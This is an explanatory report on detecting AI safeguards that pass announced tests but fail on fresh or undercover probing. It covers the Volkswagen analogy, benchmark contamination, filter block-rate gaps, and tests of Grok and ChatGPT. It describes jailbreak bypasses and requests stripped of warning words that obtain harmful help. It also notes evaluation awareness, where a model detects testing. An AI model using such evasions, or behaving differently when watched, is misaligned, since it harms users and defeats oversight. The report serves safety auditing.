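# Detecting AI safeguards that pass announced tests but fail under realistic probing

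## How can a safeguard pass its test and still fail in use?

AI companies add safeguards to their products to stop them from giving harmful help, such as help with a cyberattack or an act of violence. The companies test these safeguards, mostly before a release, and publish the scores. A score is useful only if it reflects how the safeguards perform when customers use the product, and it can fail to do so in several ways. To find out whether it does, someone has to test the product in ways the company did not expect and compare the results with the company's. Car regulators faced the same problem about a decade ago.

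### Volkswagen's diesel cars

To sell a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that the exhaust stays under a limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of polluting gases. In the main test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows the FTP-75 cycle, a fixed schedule of speeds that every manufacturer knows in advance.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five California routes that covered highways, city streets and a mountain road. The university's engine emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), later identified the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. When tested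 on rollers at the California regulator's facility, both Volkswagens passed, with NOx at roughly half the limit or less.

The harder driving on real roads, compared with laboratory rollers, probably explains part of the Volkswagens' excess emissions on the mountain route, but not their excess in the city or on the highway. The BMW exceeded the limit only on the mountain route, by a factor of about ten, and stayed at or below it on the other four. The road test was also easier in one respect, because the team started each drive with a warm engine, while the laboratory cycle includes a cold start, which usually raises emissions.

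The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the road study. EPA's *Volkswagen Violations* describes software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emission controls only during them. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The notice covered model years 2009 to 2015, so cars with this software had been on sale for about six years. A week after sending the notice, EPA announced that it would add screening for such "defeat devices" to its compliance programmes.

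The road test, unlike the laboratory test, measured the cars in conditions that the software could not match to a known test. The routes varied, and the speeds depended on traffic and terrain.

### What AI safeguards are and how companies score them

AI safeguards usually come in layers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers around Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check each exchange as it happens and block it if it looks harmful. Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse after the fact. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists much the same layers for GPT-6 Astra, plus stricter behaviour towards accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Age checks are another safeguard. According to *Our approach to age prediction*, OpenAI estimates from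 behaviour and account details whether a ChatGPT user is under 18.

The usual measure of a safeguard is its block rate, the share of harmful requests it stops. A tester collects harmful requests and sends each one to the system. A grader, often another AI model, marks whether the reply gave help that the company's policy forbids. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around safeguards), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

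A block rate alone is not enough to judge a filter, because one that blocked everything would score 100%. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, therefore counts both the harmful prompts that a filter lets through and the harmless prompts that it blocks. The number of attempts also matters. In one of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, a defence against *n* attacks counts as a success only if all *n* attacks fail, which is a much stricter requirement than a high average.

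A block rate also applies only to the set of requests it was measured on. Within days of Fable 5's launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic judged the bypass minor because weaker models could do the same work, but it trained a new classifier anyway, and says the reported technique now fails in over 99% of cases. This is a block rate on a known item, meaning a test prompt or scenario that the company has seen or could have seen. It is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported bypass, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would do on a fresh item, meaning one that an auditor has written for the occasion and that nobody has used or published before.

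The difference between the two rates is the test gap:

$$G = B_{\text{known}} - B_{\text{fresh}}$$

Both $B$ terms are block rates, and the known and fresh items must be equally difficult. If a filter stops 95 of 100 known items and 70 of 100 fresh ones, the test gap is 25 percentage points. Young calculated something close to this, accuracy on public prompts minus accuracy on newly written ones, and got 6.5 points for one filter and 57.2 for another. But he did not match the two sets for difficulty, and the example of the BMW on the mountain road suggests that a difference in difficulty can matter a good deal.

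Announced tests tend to contain known items. An announced test is one whose date, tester or content the company knows or can predict. The FTP-75 cycle is an announced test, and so is any published benchmark, even one run without warning. In an unannounced audit, the auditor tests the product as sold, through ordinary access and without warning the company.

Two kinds of tester common in this field, red teams and mystery shoppers, can get opposite results from the same safeguard. A red team is a group of people or programs that search for ways to make a safeguard fail, so that someone can judge or repair it. Anthropic, for example, wants its staff and partners to find the serious jailbreaks before malicious users do. A mystery shopper is a trained tester who poses as an ordinary customer and records what happens. The red team shows what a determined attacker could get out of a product, while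 the mystery shopper shows what a customer gets without any special effort.

### Five causes of a gap

Suppose a safeguard does well on its announced test and worse on an auditor's new requests. At least five different things could be responsible.

Test items may have leaked into the system's training data, which researchers call contamination. The most direct recent evidence comes from tests of capability, not of safeguards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, when given a problem from the public programming test HumanEval, answered it and then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their solutions and a typo from the original. The model averaged 85.2 across 20 benchmarks. Marking every leaked item wrong lowered that average to 68.6 and moved the model from first to last among the four compared. The model could presumably have solved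 some of those items anyway, so the lower score understates its ability, and the 16.6-point drop is a rough upper limit on how much the detected leaks raised its average.

A developer can also train on imitations of a benchmark's items instead of the items themselves. This is one form of tuning to the test, which means making any change, deliberate or not, that raises a test score more than it raises real protection.

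There is less evidence for an actual safeguard. *GuardNet* (2026) includes results for a filter, protectai-v2, that got a perfect F1 score on a test set overlapping with public data and zero on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a collection that was new to the filter. (F1 combines the share of attacks that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) Memorised test items may not fully explain the difference, because JBB-Behaviors may also contain requests of a kind the filter's developers didn't have in mind. Young classifies JBB-Behaviors as a public benchmark. Both descriptions can be right, because whether an item is new to a safeguard depends on when the safeguard was built as well as when the item came out.

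A safeguard may also have learned the surface form of test items rather than what makes a request harmful. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, almost never refused, and added a single alarming word unrelated to the request. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than when the same prompts contained an added neutral word. So a refusal rate depends partly on the vocabulary of the test. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that two widely used safety test sets overuse such telltale words and contain many near-duplicate items. A safeguard that mostly reacts to these words would perform well on those sets but worse with customers who phrase things differently.

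A product can also pass because it or its maker recognises the test, as happened at Volkswagen. With AI, the company might recognise an auditor's account, or the model might detect from the conversation that it is being tested. Researchers call the latter evaluation awareness, and OpenAI lists it among the limitations of its alignment results for Astra.

The version a company tests may also differ from the one it sells. OpenAI assessed Astra's behaviour towards teenagers with the teen protections switched on. In the product, those protections depend on OpenAI knowing or predicting that a user is under 18, so a 15-year-old whom the age prediction takes for an adult uses Astra without them. How a customer reaches a model can matter too. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's own app, which supplies safety instructions, than through the developer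 interface without those instructions.

Differences between the tested version and the product do not always make the product look safer than it is. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that protect the product, to measure the model's own resistance, so the complete product should do better than the published result. Sometimes a company uses one product's results for another. OpenAI (2026) generally treated the safety results for GPT-5.5 as a proxy for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with more computation per answer. An outsider may also have trouble telling which version they tested. In one set of results in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards sent some tasks to an older model, which completed 17.6% of them. Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, so the combined score of 22.0% doesn't measure either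 model alone.

Finally, the new test may be harder. When OpenAI prepared a jailbreak test for GPT-5.2, it removed the items that all of its models already handled safely, because scores on the full set were clustered near the top. In a hypothetical case, a safeguard stops 950 of 1,000 requests. Removing 800 that every model stops leaves 200, of which the safeguard stops 150. Its block rate falls from 95% to 75%, although the safeguard has not changed. Similarly, OpenAI generated the attack prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak test specifically to defeat earlier models, so it warns that those models' low scores on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

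An auditor can check whether a difference in difficulty explains the result by running a second safeguard on both sets of items, much as the road study used a BMW for comparison. If the second safeguard's performance holds steady while the first one's drops, difficulty alone is a poor explanation. This check is imperfect because some items may be hard for one design and easy for another.

### Whether intent matters

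Volkswagen designed its software to detect tests, but most of the other causes can operate without anyone deciding to mislead. Test items can enter training data because a company collected text from the web and filtered it badly. A classifier can learn to rely on alarming words because its training examples were full of them. A model may show evaluation awareness that nobody intended, and engineers have good reasons to test one layer at a time. A company could also do several of these things on purpose, such as training on the test items or submitting a specially strengthened version for testing, and the scores might look exactly the same. A safeguard can also do worse simply because a test is harder, which involves no intent by the company and no fault in the safeguard.

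An auditor who has only the scores usually cannot establish intent. Showing that protection is weak doesn't require it, because what the company intended doesn't change whether a user gets harmful help. The auditor only needs to send realistic requests to the product as sold and find a block rate below the applicable standard. To show that the announced test also overstated the protection, the auditor has to rule out a difference in difficulty between the test requests and the realistic ones. Evidence of what staff knew and did, such as code or internal documents, is needed only to accuse the company of cheating.

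Thompson and colleagues had their road measurements in May 2014, well before EPA's notice about the software, so the measurements did not depend on the notice. The rule that Volkswagen broke also depends on what a device does. EPA defines a defeat device as one that "bypasses, defeats, or renders inoperative" a required part of the emission controls, with no mention of motive.

The right fix depends on why the safeguard fails. If test items have leaked, replacing them will make the score accurate again but won't strengthen the safeguard. A filter that reacts to vocabulary needs different training, and an age check that mistakes a teenager for an adult needs to be improved.

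## How much worse do AI safeguards do on new prompts, and why?

AI safeguards often block far fewer prompts when researchers replace familiar test prompts with new ones. Young found this for several downloadable filters in November 2025, and Golchin and Wetter found it for ten language models in February 2026. In both studies, the new prompts may also have been harder, so tuning to the test may not explain the whole drop. Researchers who study leaked mathematics tests have developed ways to separate the two explanations, and most of these would work for safeguards too.

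### Ten filters and 145 new prompts

Young tested ten filters that anyone can download, from developers such as Meta, Google and Alibaba. Each is a language model that reads a request and labels it safe or unsafe. He ran each filter alone, so the results leave out the trained refusals and account monitoring that would back up a filter in a product.

The test had 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public collections, including JailbreakBench and a set of jailbreaks people used online in 2022 and 2023. The other 145 were new. A filter scored a point for each harmful prompt it blocked and each harmless prompt it let through. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best filter overall, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young ranked it first for handling unfamiliar prompts.

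These figures are accuracies, not block rates, and the two sets have very different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that let everything through would be right on 38% of the public prompts and 7% of the new ones, a gap of more than 30 points caused entirely by the different proportions.

Young's tables contain enough to estimate block rates on the harmful prompts alone. For Qwen3Guard, 33.8% of 145 is 49 correct answers. It was right on 91.2% of harmless prompts in general, so about nine of those 49 were probably harmless prompts that it let through. That leaves 40 blocked out of 135 harmful new prompts, or 30%. Across both sets it blocked about 767 of 935 harmful prompts, so it must have blocked about 727 of the 800 public ones, or 91%. The same calculation for the other filters gives these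 estimates, with the differences taken before rounding:

| Filter | Published fall in accuracy (points) | Block rate, public | Block rate, new | Fall in block rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 85% | 38% | 47 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 83% | 44% | 39 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 49% | 19% | 30 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 49% | 23% | 26 |
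| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 59% | 50% | 9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 33% | 25% | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 22% | 19% | 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 50% | 49% | 2 |

On this measure, Qwen3Guard's drop is slightly larger, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's almost disappears because most of its published drop came from the missing harmless prompts. The three filters that did best on public prompts still had the largest drops.

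The estimates are rough, partly because the paper's prompt counts are inconsistent. The rows of its table of sources add up to 610 harmless prompts, but the table gives the total as 510. The estimates use 510 because it fits the published accuracies. The assumption about the ten harmless new prompts matters less. If Qwen3Guard had got all ten wrong, its block rate on new prompts would be 36%, which is still a fall of 53 points. The small number of new prompts also adds a sampling error of several points.

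In the paper's text, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lets through 12.5% of harmful prompts, but the results table implies about 50%. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that in 11.1% of its responses the filter answered the request instead of classifying it, and the scoring may count these replies as errors but not as harmful prompts let through. In a real product, the effect of a missing verdict would depend on whether the surrounding software blocks the request or passes it on.

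### Whether the new prompts were a fair comparison

The content of the new prompts might explain Qwen3Guard's fall, though the mix of prompts can't. Some prompts labelled harmful seem innocent. One of the edge cases asks which household chemicals people should never mix, which is ordinary safety advice. Another prompt asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. Allowing these prompts is arguably correct, but the scoring counts it as a miss. The experts who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), so careless labelling is unlikely, but they may all have applied too strict a standard.

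Mislabelling would have to be very common to explain the whole drop, though. Qwen3Guard blocked about 40 of the 135 new prompts. That would match its 91% block rate on public prompts only if 44 of the new prompts were truly harmful and the other 91 were innocent. If a third of the 135 were innocent and Qwen3Guard let all of those through, it would have blocked 44% of the rest, still less than half its rate on public prompts.

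Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young concedes that the new prompts may favour styles of attack that their writer expected to succeed. Error rates also varied widely among the public prompts. Averaged over all ten filters, they were between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench and 57% on the jailbreaks from the web, compared with between 77% and 97% on the five kinds of new prompt with published figures. The web jailbreaks had been public for about two years, so being public doesn't by itself make a prompt easy to block.

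Three filters block harmful prompts at similar rates on both sets, but this is weak evidence that the sets are equally hard. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B block between 50% and 58% of harmful prompts, but also about 35% of harmless ones, so neither is good at telling them apart. A filter that blocked prompts at random would have the same block rate on any set, however hard. LlamaGuard-3-8B blocks so few harmful prompts that its rate has little room to fall.

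Young also ran five of the filters with seven different instruction templates, and Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. He takes this as a sign that the filter understands meaning, although he also suggests that it has overfitted to public prompts. The result is consistent with overfitting, because nine in ten of the prompts in that experiment were public, and a filter tuned to them could do well under every template.

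Young doesn't claim to have proved contamination, and he lists other possible explanations, including a change in the kind of prompt and overfitting to the style of public prompts. An overfitted filter would protect customers poorly even if its developer had never trained it on any test items.

### Requests without warning words

Golchin and Wetter examined the test sets before testing any model. They chose AdvBench, which has 520 harmful requests, and the standard version of HarmBench, which has 200, because much other safety research builds on them. They measured how similar the requests in each set were, using a score that gives identical texts 1. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's requests had a near-copy in the set. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench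 had far fewer duplicates, 16% at 0.85, but still more than the 3.5% in a GSM8K sample of the same size.

A safeguard that handles one request well gets credit again for every near-copy, so AdvBench's 520 requests provide much less evidence than 520 independent ones would. Both sets also rely heavily on obvious warning words, such as the names of crimes and phrases about not getting caught. Golchin and Wetter argue that people with bad intentions rarely write this way.

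On average, ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, gave harmful help far more often when requests were rewritten without the warning words. On AdvBench, the mean attack success rate, the share of requests that obtained harmful help, was 3.86% for the original requests and 87.54% for the rewritten ones. On HarmBench, it rose from 10.55% to 79.10%. It also rose from 3.54% to 88.06% on StrongREJECT, a third set that had played no part in developing the method. Near-duplicates had been removed before the comparison, which reduced AdvBench to 207 requests, so repetition can't have inflated the starting figures.

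Every model gave harmful help much more often when the requests were rewritten. GPT-4o did so on none of the original AdvBench requests but on 81% of the rewritten ones, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 went from 2% to 80%. Companies have since released newer models, whose safeguards may do better.

These results show safeguard failures only if the rewritten requests kept their original harmful aim. The study's AI judge therefore received a statement of that aim and instructions to rate a response as safer if it didn't serve it. A rewritten request counted as a success only if the response was also usable in the real world. On a sample of 100 responses, the judge agreed with the majority of three human experts 90% of the time about safety and 94% of the time about usability. The experts agreed with one another less often.

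That check covers the ratings of responses and doesn't directly test whether the rewritten requests kept their original aim. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the results, so it could have made the same mistake twice. Still, a judge that is wrong about one response in ten can't by itself explain a rise of 84 points.

It is less clear that the warning words caused the whole rise, because the rewriting also changed other features of the requests. The Qwen3.5-4B experiment isolates the effect of vocabulary better because its prompts differed by only one word, but it measured needless refusals rather than harmful help.

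The comparison is better matched than Young's because each rewritten request has an original with the same subject and intended aim. However, the two versions aren't equally difficult, because the rewriting was meant to remove what safeguards react to. The study therefore measures how far public test sets overstate protection against less obvious requests. To measure the test gap in the strict sense, an auditor would need new requests that are about as obvious as the known ones.

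If a harmful request can't be distinguished from a legitimate question, any safeguard that blocks it will block legitimate questions too. An auditor could find out how close a filter is to this limit by adding harmless requests in the same style to the test and checking whether the filter can tell them apart from the harmful ones.

### How GSM1k matched its questions

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) is some of the most careful work on separating leakage from difficulty. It introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to be as similar to GSM8K as possible. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same estimated number of solution steps and wrote an original problem with that number, and was not allowed to use language models. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended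 solution, and the team discarded any problem where the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then dropped 170 of these so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models do worse with bigger numbers.

They then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K or 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new set was perhaps slightly easier. They also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are too old to have seen GSM8K, and each did about equally well on both sets.

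Among newer models, Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, from 43.7% to 35.7%. Several other small models lost between 5 and 7 points. The leading models of the time lost almost nothing. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on the old problems and 92.9% on the new ones, and Claude 3 Opus scored 2 points higher on the new ones.

These drops are far smaller than the drops for safeguards. Solving math problems and refusing harmful requests are different tasks, so the contrast doesn't prove that difficulty explains the rest of the safeguards' drop. But it is a good reason to test safeguards on new prompts as difficult as the old ones before blaming leakage for a 60-point drop.

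A lower score on new questions doesn't prove contamination, even when the new questions closely match the old ones. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of AI benchmarks, takes the drops on new GSM8K-style questions as a likely sign of contamination. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious. They measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8K, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models with larger drops tended to assign the text higher probability, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

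Some models are exceptions to this pattern. A model called Math-Shepherd lost 7.2 points although it assigned a relatively low probability to the text of GSM8K, so a model can have a gap without having seen the questions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar problems, or chosen between versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Any safeguard developer could do the second. A company that trains twenty versions of a filter and releases the one that scores best on a public test set has tuned the filter to that test, even if the training data contained none of the test items.

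Test settings can also produce a gap. When the team changed the worked examples and answer format in the instructions, the gap for DeepSeek's mathematics model went from −3.1 points to +6.4. That model got 18.7% of GSM8K right under the first format and 76.0% under the second, probably because the automatic marking had rejected many of the first set of answers for their layout. Llama-3-70B's gap moved the other way, from +1.1 to −3.4. An auditor who sees a gap of a few points should therefore repeat the test with different settings before trying to explain the gap.

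### Cheaper ways to get a comparison set

GSM1k was expensive, with its annotators earning about $180,000 in total. It could also become less useful if its problems leaked. The team had to send the problems to companies to test their private models, so it held back a few extra ones.

One approach that takes less work is to use items that appeared after the model's training ended, which the model can't have seen. But Braun (2026) explains in *Excess Separability* that items from different periods also differ in topic and vocabulary, so a gap in results reflects those differences as well as leakage. Braun cites research in which a program with no access to the model could tell old items from new ones from their text alone.

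The same would apply to safeguards, because harmful requests change over time. Requests for help with cyberattacks, for example, follow newly discovered software flaws. A product's safeguards may also have been trained at different times. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 after the model's launch, so a prompt written after the model was trained could still predate the classifier's training.

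Braun proposes a strict standard for the comparison set. If there were no contamination, someone who saw only an item's text should do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. GSM1k's odd-one-out test is one way to check this. Young's new prompts would almost certainly fail, since he says they differ in style from the public ones.

Braun describes only one method that meets the standard exactly, which is to split a single set at random before training and let the model see one half. Because the split is random, the halves should be equally hard, apart from random variation. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) also splits a single set, adding 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions to the training data of three open models and leaving out the other 659.

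An auditor could do much the same without access to a company's training. The auditor would write one batch of prompts, pick half at random to publish or give to the company, and keep the rest secret. If a later version of the safeguard blocks clearly more of the disclosed half, disclosure is the likely cause. This method only works for prompts that are still secret when the auditor starts, so it can't show whether existing public sets have leaked into training.

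Rewording old items takes even less work, but a reworded item isn't necessarily fresh. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), training on reworded test questions raised a Llama-2 model's GSM8K score from 28.7 to 95.3. A company could likewise train a filter on paraphrases of a public test set. The filter might then do very well on the originals and on further paraphrases, but no better on other prompts.

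Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, deliberately trained models on GSM8K questions, then used both reworded and newly generated questions to estimate how much this had inflated the scores. In the models where rewording revealed any inflation, the estimate from new questions was on average 2.28 times as large. An auditor who only rewords known prompts would probably also underestimate how much a safeguard has been tuned to them.

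### Subtracting the reference gap

When a perfect match is out of reach, an auditor can use a second safeguard to estimate how much harder the fresh items are. Call the safeguard under suspicion $S$. The reference, $R$, is a safeguard that has never seen the known items. The estimate of inflation is the suspect's gap minus the reference's gap:

$$D = (B^{S}_{\text{known}} - B^{S}_{\text{fresh}}) - (B^{R}_{\text{known}} - B^{R}_{\text{fresh}})$$

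Suppose the suspect safeguard blocks 92% of known items and 61% of fresh ones, a gap of 31 points. The reference safeguard blocks 80% and 68%, a gap of 12. The reference can't have learned the known items, so its gap is presumably due to the fresh items being harder. The other 19 points of the suspect's gap are the estimate of how much tuning to the test has raised its score.

This calculation only works if the reference wasn't tuned on the known items. If it was, part of its gap comes from that tuning, and subtracting the gap makes $D$ too small. The calculation also assumes that harder items lower every safeguard's score by the same number of points, which is often false.

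### Floors and ceilings

A system older than the test is the safest reference, because it can't have trained on the items. But old systems are often weak, and a block rate or score that is already near zero can't fall much further, which is called a floor effect. In the GSM1k study, the old model GPT-2 XL solved 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k. Its score couldn't have dropped by even one point, however hard the new problems were, so its steady score is almost no evidence that the two sets are equally hard. Most of that evidence has to come from the tests with human solvers.

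The same thing can happen with a safeguard. If the reference in the example above had blocked 4% of known items and 3% of fresh ones, $D$ would be 30 points, and nearly all of the suspect's gap would look like tuning even if it had another cause.

Scores near 100% can also distort the comparison, a problem called a ceiling effect. A very strong reference might block 99% of known items and 98% of fresh ones even if the fresh items were much harder. Subtracting its one-point gap from a weaker suspect's gap would again make the suspect look tuned to the test. A suspect near the ceiling causes the opposite error. If it would have blocked 97% of the known items without training on them, that training can add at most 3 points, so $D$ will be small however thoroughly the company trained it on those items.

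The problem also arises with less extreme scores. Suppose the fresh items halve every safeguard's odds of blocking (blocks divided by misses). A reference that blocks 95% of known items has odds of 19 to 1. These fall to 9.5 to 1, or about 90.5%, a loss of about 4.5 points. A suspect that blocks 60% of known items has odds of 1.5 to 1. These fall to 0.75 to 1, or about 43%, a loss of about 17 points. The formula then gives $D$ of about 13 points, although neither safeguard was tuned to the known items.

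Dekoninck and colleagues deal with this by using many reference models instead of one. They fit a curve relating scores on the new test to scores on the original, then use it to predict the suspect model's original score from its new one. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test and 72% on the original, a raw gap of 12 points. But the original test is harder, and the curve predicts that an untuned model scoring 60% on the new test would get only 37% on the original. The estimated inflation is therefore 35 points.

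They checked the method on 61 models they had deliberately contaminated. It flagged 98% of them when it used newly generated questions for comparison. Because they had leaked only half of each test, they could also compare their estimates with the true inflation, and the two agreed closely. Three models were clear exceptions. Each had a perfect score on the leaked half and could score no higher, which limited the true inflation and made the estimates too high.

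More references don't remove the need for a good set of fresh problems. Dekoninck and colleagues used new problems from GPT-4 Turbo and estimated that Mistral-7B-v0.1's GSM8K score was inflated by 8.3 points. Zhang and colleagues found a drop of 2.7 points for the same model on hand-written problems. When Dekoninck and colleagues used a multiple-choice mathematics test as the comparison, the score of Microsoft's small model Phi-2 appeared to be inflated by 36 points. They suspect that the format was largely responsible, because the test required an immediate answer and Phi-2's training had focused on reasoning. An auditor who compared single public prompts with long fresh conversations could make a similar mistake.

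The estimated inflation can depend heavily on the choice of reference, as Young's filters show. Qwen3Guard's is 58 points (61 minus 3) with LlamaGuard-3-8B as the reference, but only 14 points (61 minus 47) with WildGuard-7B. The 58-point estimate is probably too high, because LlamaGuard-3-8B blocks so little to begin with. WildGuard-7B is much closer to Qwen3Guard in strength, but it may have been trained on the same public collections, which would make the 14-point estimate too low.

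The older filter in the study, a community version of LlamaGuard-7B (a 2023 design), doesn't help narrow the range either, because it blocked only 4.5% of harmful prompts. To narrow it, an auditor would need a filter that does about as well as Qwen3Guard on fresh prompts and whose developer can show that the public sets weren't used to build it.

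## What have undercover tests of AI products found so far?

Undercover tests in 2025 and 2026 found that Grok and ChatGPT often behaved in ways that their makers said they had prevented. Journalists, campaign groups and Brazilian authorities ran the tests, mostly through ordinary accounts. The results leave little doubt that these failures happen, but they are weaker evidence of how often customers encounter them, because the testers wrote the requests themselves and seldom included harmless requests for comparison.

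### Grok's image limits

In January 2026, Elon Musk's social media company X restricted the chatbot Grok after users had used it to make huge numbers of sexualised images of real people, including some children. The German broadcaster DW quotes X as saying it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. That account answers users publicly on X, but people can also chat with Grok privately.

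Nine Reuters reporters in the US and UK tested the chatbot Grok (Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*). They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, told Grok that the person had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Grok produced such images in 45 of 55 attempts between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January.

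The block rate rose from 18% to 33%, but this is weak evidence that xAI, which makes Grok, had improved the safeguard. Even if all the prompts were equally hard and independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Some were follow-ups in the same conversation, so the prompts weren't independent.

Those block rates also count every attempt that produced no sexualised image as a block, whatever the reason. Across the two batches there were 24 such attempts, and Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of them. In others it gave no reply, showed a generic error or drew a different person. If only those seven count as refusals, Grok refused 7% of the 98 requests.

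The reporters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which declined them all. So a safeguard could recognise these requests. But Reuters did not report testing any harmless requests, so these chatbots may refuse to edit any photograph of a person.

Whether the test contradicted X depends on the claim. The mid-January statement about the Grok account did not clearly cover the private chatbot. X made a much broader claim in a letter to Brazilian authorities dated 27 January. Dias (2026), in *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*, quotes X as saying that since 20 January it had blocked all users worldwide from making non-consensual images of real people, through either Grok or the account. The reporters got their 29 images on the day of that letter and the day after.

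A single counterexample disproves a claim that no user can do something, so the small number of prompts doesn't matter here. It would matter if X had claimed to block 90% of such requests. The reporters had in fact agreed to the use of their photographs, and X could raise this as an objection, but Grok had been told that they hadn't agreed. xAI's only reply to Reuters was "Legacy Media Lies", and neither xAI nor X answered detailed questions.

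Brazil's federal prosecutors, data protection agency and consumer secretariat also had their technical teams test Grok. In February, the agencies announced that preliminary tests pointed to continuing failures, and ordered X to fix them. Dias doesn't report how many accounts or prompts the teams used or how many failures they found, so we can't calculate a failure rate from that report.

X had told the authorities that it had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts. These figures can't show how well the safeguard works, because they leave out the requests that Grok blocked and the images that nobody found. The agencies then ordered X to report removals and suspensions every month. Those reports will have the same weakness unless X adds the number of harmful requests and the share that Grok blocked.

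### ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds

*Fake Friend* (2025), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports two tests of ChatGPT. In the first, researchers opened three free accounts registered to 13-year-olds and sent 20 prepared prompts from each, on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, or alcohol and drugs. An answer counted as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it came with a warning. By that standard, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer.

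For the second test, the researchers sent the same prompts 20 times each through OpenAI's API, the interface that software developers use. They judged 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful, which is the source of the report's best-known figure, 53%. That figure therefore describes the model behind the API, not what happened on the teenagers' accounts.

ChatGPT gave harmful responses to nine more prompts on the accounts than through the API, where 36 of the 60 prompts produced at least one harmful response in 20 tries. The centre suspects that hidden instructions in the ChatGPT app made the model more compliant. But on the accounts, the researchers also retried refused prompts with a simple excuse and took up ChatGPT's suggestions for further questions, which could explain the difference.

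The failures were reproducible across the 20 repetitions. All 638 harmful responses came from 36 prompts, which failed an average of about 18 times in 20 tries, while the other 24 prompts never failed. But repeating a question gives little evidence of how ChatGPT would answer a different one. Treating the 60 prompts as a sample of similar questions gives the 53% a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for 1,200 independent questions.

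The failure rate also depends on the choice of prompts. The researchers drew on earlier studies and online forums, and published the full list. Some prompts ask for plainly dangerous information, while others are ordinary health questions, such as whether picking at skin delays healing or which foods relieve stress. The researchers labelled the answers, not the questions, so a mild question didn't automatically count as a failure, but a list with more mild questions would probably have produced a lower rate. The study had no separate set of harmless requests.

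The centre compared its results with OpenAI's published rules. The terms of use required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but nobody asked the testers for proof. The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, barred those models from encouraging or enabling self-harm. These rules set standards of conduct but include no score to compare with the 53%. OpenAI responded that it was still refining how ChatGPT recognises and handles sensitive situations (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*).

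### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after launch

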